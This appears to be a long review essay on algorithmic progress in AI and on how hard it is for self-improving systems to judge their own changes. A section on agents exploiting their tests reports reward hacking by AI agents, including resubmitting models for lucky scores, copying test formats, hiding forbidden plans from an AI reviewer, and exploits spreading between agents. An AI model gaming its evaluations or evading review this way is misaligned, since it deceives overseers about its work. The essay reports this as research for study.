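People have searched for better AI designs for decades, mostly by changing one thing at a time and keeping what worked. AI agents have been searching for only a couple of years. Researchers usually measure the gains as algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed result, which excludes gains from faster chips and larger budgets. If matching last year's accuracy takes half as many operations this year, efficiency has doubled.

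### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that a model's error $L$ depends on its number of weights $N$, its number of training tokens $D$ and the date $t$, roughly as follows:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}.$$

The factors $e^{at}$ and $e^{bt}$ represent how much more effective each weight and each token becomes as methods improve. If after a year each weight and each token is as effective as 1.7 old ones, reaching the same error takes about 2.9 times less computation, because training computation is proportional to $N \times D$. The fit to the data gave a similar rate, with the computation needed for a fixed error halving about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

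Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's overall capability from its benchmark results, and its main method gives a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is about how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls.

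Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, so these estimates depend on few models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times. Catching up can also appear to take less computation than it does, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, but this required training the larger model first.

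### Which changes produced the gains

Ho and colleagues estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of language network) to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The total stayed below 100 times even with generous allowances for changes they did not test.

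Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and subtracted the part of the error that no model could avoid. The remaining error fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers, where $C$ is the computation used. Halving it takes about 31,000 times more computation with an LSTM but only about 1,700 times more with a transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with computation. In the experiments, this advantage was 7.9-fold at one error level and 29-fold at a lower one.

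Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the budgets of 2023 and split the total gain into three parts:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| A better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |

The parts multiply to about 3,400, or nearly 12 doublings, and the first two changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total is very uncertain because the experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of a 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, but the same two changes would still account for most of it.

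If this is right, much of the measured progress did not require new ideas. A company that trained the same transformer design on a larger budget every year would seem to make steady algorithmic progress relative to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one modern kind of transformer gains 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

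*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up and needed such methods. With fixed budgets, they might have searched for and found different ones.

Better data also contributed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study for Dwarkesh Podcast, combined a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. At a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data reduced the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold per year), well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. The test questions were fairly easy, and small networks may depend more on clean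 data than large ones do. Still, choosing data is also a design decision, and engineers improved it in the ordinary way, by filtering web pages differently and checking whether the trained model did better.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model in the least time, and it records each improvement separately. Each run uses eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and ends when the model's error on held-out web text falls to 3.28, which is equivalent to choosing each next token from about 27 equally likely ones.

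The contest started in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds, 400 times faster, in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). The table shows some of the steps. The first records come from *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), and the rest come from Brunborg's list.

| Old record | New record | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
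| 45 min | 31.4 min | Tuned step size, new encoding of word positions | 30% |
| 31.4 min | 24.9 min | The Muon optimiser | 21% |
| 22.3 min | 15.2 min | Four changes to the architecture | 32% |
| 8.2 min | 7.8 min | Less precise numbers | 5% |
| 214.2 s | 204 s | A tighter cap on the network's output scores | 4.8% |
| 149 s | 148.6 s | A different calculation inside Muon | 0.3% |
| 39.9 s | 6.7 s | Hints from n-grams | 83% |

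Brunborg lists 29 successive improvements that together cut the time by 38%, from 214.2 to 132.2 seconds. Most were small, with a median saving of 1.2% and a maximum of 7.6%.

A large gain was still possible after a period of small steps. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Brunborg's change improved the record more than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. It uses n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. The token that usually follows a given run is a strong clue to what comes next, so a small network that receives such clues presumably has less to learn. The gain may not carry over to large networks, which have room to learn these patterns themselves.

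In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set by March 2026. Together, these records made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. Early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate account for a factor of 21, so most of the progress needed no deep insight. AI agents shared the credit for four records.

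Some of the improvements proved useful elsewhere. The optimiser Muon came from the speedrun and was then used to train two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training a model to the level of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, with many of the latest savings coming from speedrun code. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in cost.

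METR warns that the list contains only successes, so it gives little indication of how many attempts each record took. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a count for a related contest that measures training steps instead of time. Two AI agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 GPU hours, and the best result lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

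### How often published changes fail

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) compared more than 40 published changes to the transformer in the same code, on networks with about 220 million weights. Most brought no improvement, even though their inventors had reported one.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, did the same for newer ideas. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified network) on networks with 1.2 billion weights, using the same text and training settings. To see how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified network three times, and it averaged 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53% on 12 tests.

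| Standard of evidence | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Corrected for making 19 comparisons | 2 | 12 | 5 |

The correction is needed because testing 19 useless changes would produce about one "significant" result by luck. One of the two remaining improvements then failed at 3 billion weights, where training broke down in all three attempts. That left Softpick, which lets attention ignore less relevant tokens completely and had raised the average score by 0.9 points.

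One success in 19 probably understates how many of the ideas work. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each modification, and with this much random variation a single run could not establish a gain below about 0.6 points. Two of the modifications, QK-norm and ReLU², each gained 0.5 points and so failed the corrected test, but both were among the four architecture changes that cut the speedrun record from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes.

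However, all 19 ideas had already looked good to their inventors, so the success rate among untested ideas must be lower. Even so, a search of this size is feasible. Each run took 16 hours on eight accelerators, so testing all 19 once took about 2,400 accelerator hours.

### Two readings of the record

This history is evidence against the claim that AI design is intractable in practice. Engineers made training far more efficient by trying changes and discarding most of them, without ever finding the best network or a general method for recognising improvements.

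The same has happened with problems known to be NP-hard. Ho and colleagues cite a study of mixed-integer programming, which is used for tasks such as scheduling. Over 20 years, better algorithms and faster computers cut the solving time for 62% of the problems in a benchmark from more than a day each to an average of 104 seconds. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace of fields including chess, Go and logical satisfiability. Better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that added up fairly smoothly. Grace called these estimates optimistic, since people tend to measure the fields that are doing well.

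The other reading is that this progress required rapidly growing resources. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold per year since ChatGPT appeared. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if it stopped, new ideas would also become harder to find, because an invention that helps mainly at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

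A rough calculation shows how much the two readings depend on uncertain numbers. Suppose that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, then

$$r = \frac{\log(\text{yearly growth factor of efficiency})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor of effort})}.$$

If effort grows 2.4-fold a year, then $r \approx 1.25$ for an efficiency gain of 3-fold a year, 2.6 for Ho's guess of 10-fold, and 0.5 for the 1.57-fold gain from the small-scale data study. If AI systems did all the research, doubling their efficiency would let the same chips do twice as much of it. Each doubling would then arrive sooner than the last if $r$ were above 1, and later if it were below 1.

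The calculation attributes all the progress to researchers. If growing computation produced part of it, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the true $r$ is lower. Ho concludes that a runaway based on software alone is less likely than he or she had thought, though still possible. But Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

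Even the low estimates of efficiency gains are hard to reconcile with the logarithmic returns of Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle". Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 76-fold total gain for small networks, including rough allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. Reaching 76 on a logarithmic curve would take about $10^{33}$ units of work. A critic could answer that efficiency is the wrong measure because people care about what a system can do. Returns look much poorer by that measure, since a tenfold gain in efficiency reduces a transformer's avoidable error by only about 19%. The value of that reduction depends on which new tasks it makes possible, which the error does not measure.

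## Telling whether a change is an improvement

Efficiency gains are easy to recognise because anyone can measure a network's error and the computation it used. A critic can accept the record of these gains and still expect self-improvement to stall, because a system that cannot tell whether a change makes it better overall will either reject good changes or accumulate bad ones. The critic can also grant that improvement is decidable when tests have a time limit, and that practical systems work without proof that a change is an improvement.

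Ordinary measurement problems make it hard to tell whether a change to an AI system is an improvement. A change may help with some tasks and hurt others. A higher score may be due to luck, or the gain may disappear in a larger network. Selecting for a proxy score can lower the true score, and an agent may raise the proxy score without doing the task. Some goals have no score and can only be judged by expert opinion.

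### Better at chess, worse at poker

Making code compute the same numbers in less time and memory makes nothing worse, so Yampolskiy's claim that "no change is strictly an improvement" is false if taken literally. Yampolskiy's reason for the claim is that every gain in one area comes with a loss in another, as when one program is better at chess and another at poker.

Trade-offs are common, though. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Which model is better therefore depends on how much weight software engineering is given.

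Once somebody decides how much weight each task gets, the comparison has an answer. If a change adds 10 points at chess and subtracts 4 at poker, it raises the weighted average whenever chess has more than 2/7 of the weight. A developer can also keep both versions and use each for its own game, but must then store two programs.

A stricter developer can refuse trade-offs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception in small language models. They used three to five tests for each failure and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each test. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these results, which is 0 if any test shows no improvement. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary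 average of 33% but a geometric mean of 0. This rule doesn't protect abilities that the tests leave out.

### How many questions a half-point gain takes

A test has a limited number of questions, and a different selection would give a slightly different score. Suppose two models each answer about half of all questions correctly, and each takes its own test of $n$ random questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

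$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

A common rule is to trust a difference only if it exceeds two standard errors. For a gain of half a percentage point, this means $2\sqrt{0.5/n}=0.005$, so each model has to answer $n=80{,}000$ questions. Even then, a change that truly adds half a point would pass this test only half the time, because chance is as likely to reduce the measured gain as to increase it. Passing five times out of six takes about 180,000 questions per model.

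A paired test needs far fewer questions because both models answer the same ones, and those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one model is right on a fraction $D$ of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{D/n}$, and the two-standard-error rule requires $160{,}000 \times D$ questions. The test then needs 16,000 questions if $D$ is 10% and 3,200 if it is 2%. Small changes often leave most answers the same, so pairing helps most when the gain is small.

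However, using more questions does not remove the randomness of training. Zhao and colleagues' three runs of the same network differed by almost 0.4 points, so an engineer looking for a half-point gain also has to train each design several times.

Small tests can also miss large losses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, which they measured with three tests of 200 or 300 questions. With so few questions, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods for all ten failures passed, although they all made the models worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. If a self-improving system used each new version as the baseline for the next, it could lose ten points in every round and still pass.

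Choosing the best of many noisy scores adds another error. If 150 equally good methods each took a 200-question test and got about half the questions right, the luckiest would score roughly nine percentage points above its true level. Testing the winner again on new questions corrects for this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did so with a test that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the original model for all ten failures.

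A self-improving system can misjudge some changes as long as it is right often enough. Suppose that each proposal either raises or lowers the score by half a point, that these effects add up, and that the standard error of the measured difference is also half a point (20,000 questions per model in an unpaired test). The table shows the average result of 100 proposals under two rules.

| Good proposals | Rule for accepting | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Net change |
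|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Any measured gain | 42 | 8 | +17 points |
| 10 | Any measured gain | 8 | 14 | −3 points |
| 10 | A measured gain above 1 point | 1.6 | 0.1 | +0.7 points |

When few proposed changes are improvements, a loose rule for accepting them makes the system worse. A stricter rule restores progress but rejects most of the improvements. Noise in the measurements therefore slows progress and uses more resources. Better proposals help because fewer of the accepted changes are mistakes.

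### Speedups that shrink in larger networks

Developers usually test ideas on small networks, and a gain found there may not carry over to larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined this for optimisers such as Lion and Muon. Inventors of new optimisers had often claimed that their methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, yet most developers kept using AdamW.

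Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals on networks of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and extrapolated the settings for the largest network from the smaller ones. The best rivals were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW on the smallest networks, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. A 1.1-fold speedup reduces the training text needed to reach a given error by about 9%, compared with 50% for a twofold speedup.

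Many of the larger claimed improvements came from comparisons with weak baselines. Changing only the step size in a widely used AdamW recipe made training a network of 100 million weights up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore look twice as fast as that recipe without being any better than well-tuned AdamW. Giving both optimisers the same settings is also unfair, because different optimisers can need different settings. Lion, for example, worked best when weights were pulled towards zero (weight decay) about six times as strongly as with AdamW.

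Stopping training early can also make the worse optimiser look better. Engineers reduce the step size towards the end of training, and the ranking of two optimisers can flip as they do so. The ranking can change with the amount of training text too. Muon was the best optimiser with smaller amounts, but Soap and Kron beat it at eight times the standard amount.

Even careful comparisons can disagree. Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the smaller batches of text that Semenov's group used at each step, which suited its hardware.

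Small tests can also understate the value of an idea like the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with the amount of computation. Developers can deal with both errors by testing at several sizes, following the trend and confirming only the best candidates in large networks. But a network with 1.2 billion weights is still small by current standards, and few developers can afford even one full-size run to confirm a result.

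### Accepted changes that lower the true score

Repeated selection can make a system worse even when the test has no noise. Moser and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2, using a test with a time limit. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually gets right, and the measured score counts only those it gets right in time. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original program gets them all right but too slowly. Each update makes the program fast at one task and wrong on another, which raises the measured score and lowers the true score.

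| Updates | Right and in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that accepts every increase in the measured score accepts all five updates. The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. This happens without anyone trying to fool the test, because losing an answer that was already too slow to count doesn't change the measured score.

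The example is artificial, since few engineers would use a test that gives a perfect program a score of zero. But it shows that checking every step against a proxy guarantees nothing about the true score after many steps.

Moser and colleagues recommend a quick test in each round and a larger one from time to time. If the larger test allows enough time for the slow answers, running it after the second update would give 8, down from the original 10, and the developer could go back to the first version. If the larger test takes 20 times as long as the quick one, running it once every 20 rounds only doubles the total testing time.

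However, the larger test also has a limit, and it can't detect drift beyond that limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift could grow if the source of the proposals adapted to the testing schedule. Yampolskiy raises a related worry that bugs that do no harm at first are hard to detect and could build up over many versions until they break the system or distort its evaluation of later versions.

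### Agents that exploit their tests

Agents that search for higher scores sometimes raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents produced. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a test or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI model that reviewed their code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

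Cheating was rare in this case, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about research runs at Arcadia Impact, reports that models told to raise a score sometimes cheat openly, and that it is hard to predict when they will. Each run produces a couple of hundred code changes described in dense jargon, and researchers who read through them often get the wrong impression.

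Exploits can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and forbade them to exploit it. Among agents working alone, 7% exploited it anyway. In teams with a shared record of accepted work, 94% of agents exploited it after seeing a teammate's accepted exploit, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every exploit, 59 of 172 agents still copied one.

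These figures come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted exploit. Warnings also worked well if they came before an exploit was accepted into the record. One exploit led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings.

The result matters for AI research because agents often build on one another's accepted work, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents did through a shared leaderboard. A single false improvement could lead to many more. But Vaid planted the first exploit in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often a first exploit would occur in real research.

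### Scores and expert opinions

When a goal has a reliable score, agents can make up for weak ideas by testing many of them. For seven of the ten failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to find a method that beat it. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

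The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results. Still, cheap trials are an advantage of having a score, and an agent cost about 4 dollars an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Models do much worse when they have to match expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs,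 the uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The standard is uncertain because the researchers' agreement was only 53% before discussion and filtering, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web.

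Other evidence suggests that models are poor judges of research. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes SoundnessBench, which contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 when people graded the work, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. An earlier article, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives three reasons for such gaps: benchmarks often measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people, they often include only tasks that are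 easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias would be bad at deciding which of its own proposed changes to accept.

### What outcomes can check

Much of AI design can be checked objectively. An engineer can check a new optimiser by measuring the network's error on text it has not seen, a faster program by timing it, and a formal proof by running a proof checker. For example, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used AI models to speed up a training script. Judged by the script's running time, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

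Checking outcomes also partly addresses another of Yampolskiy's worries, that a system would have to test intelligence above its own level. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best raised the early version's score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But an AI model graded these tests, which makes them less reliable than timing a program.

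Chen and colleagues' survey ranks proof checkers as the most reliable check, followed by running the code, AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. They find that success at self-improvement roughly follows this order. In one experiment they cite, models criticised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. Progress resumed when a single outside check was added in the third round.

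Outcome checks can measure some research judgement. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes all the code. If an expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach some score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best of at least two experts on each task. The low agreement with experts on TASTE therefore doesn't show that models choose experiments badly when they can learn from the results. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results.

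Somebody still has to choose which outcomes to measure. A proof checker confirms that a theorem is true but not that it is useful. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues add that a system with an accurate score could keep improving on a question that is no longer worth answering, and that the score would not show this.

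A new research direction may also take months to produce a result, so people or models have to judge which directions to pursue before the outcome is known. Suppose exactly one proposal in every pair would succeed. A judge who picks it 60% of the time needs an average of 1.67 projects per success, and one who picks it 77% of the time needs 1.30. The weaker judge needs 28% more projects for each success, which slows the search but doesn't stop it.

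This calculation assumes that people eventually find out whether a project succeeded, but for some goals they may not. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which requires knowing what a model believes and intends. If a new training method makes a model appear more honest, it may be more honest or only better at hiding its deception, and researchers cannot tell which from a higher score on the same tests.
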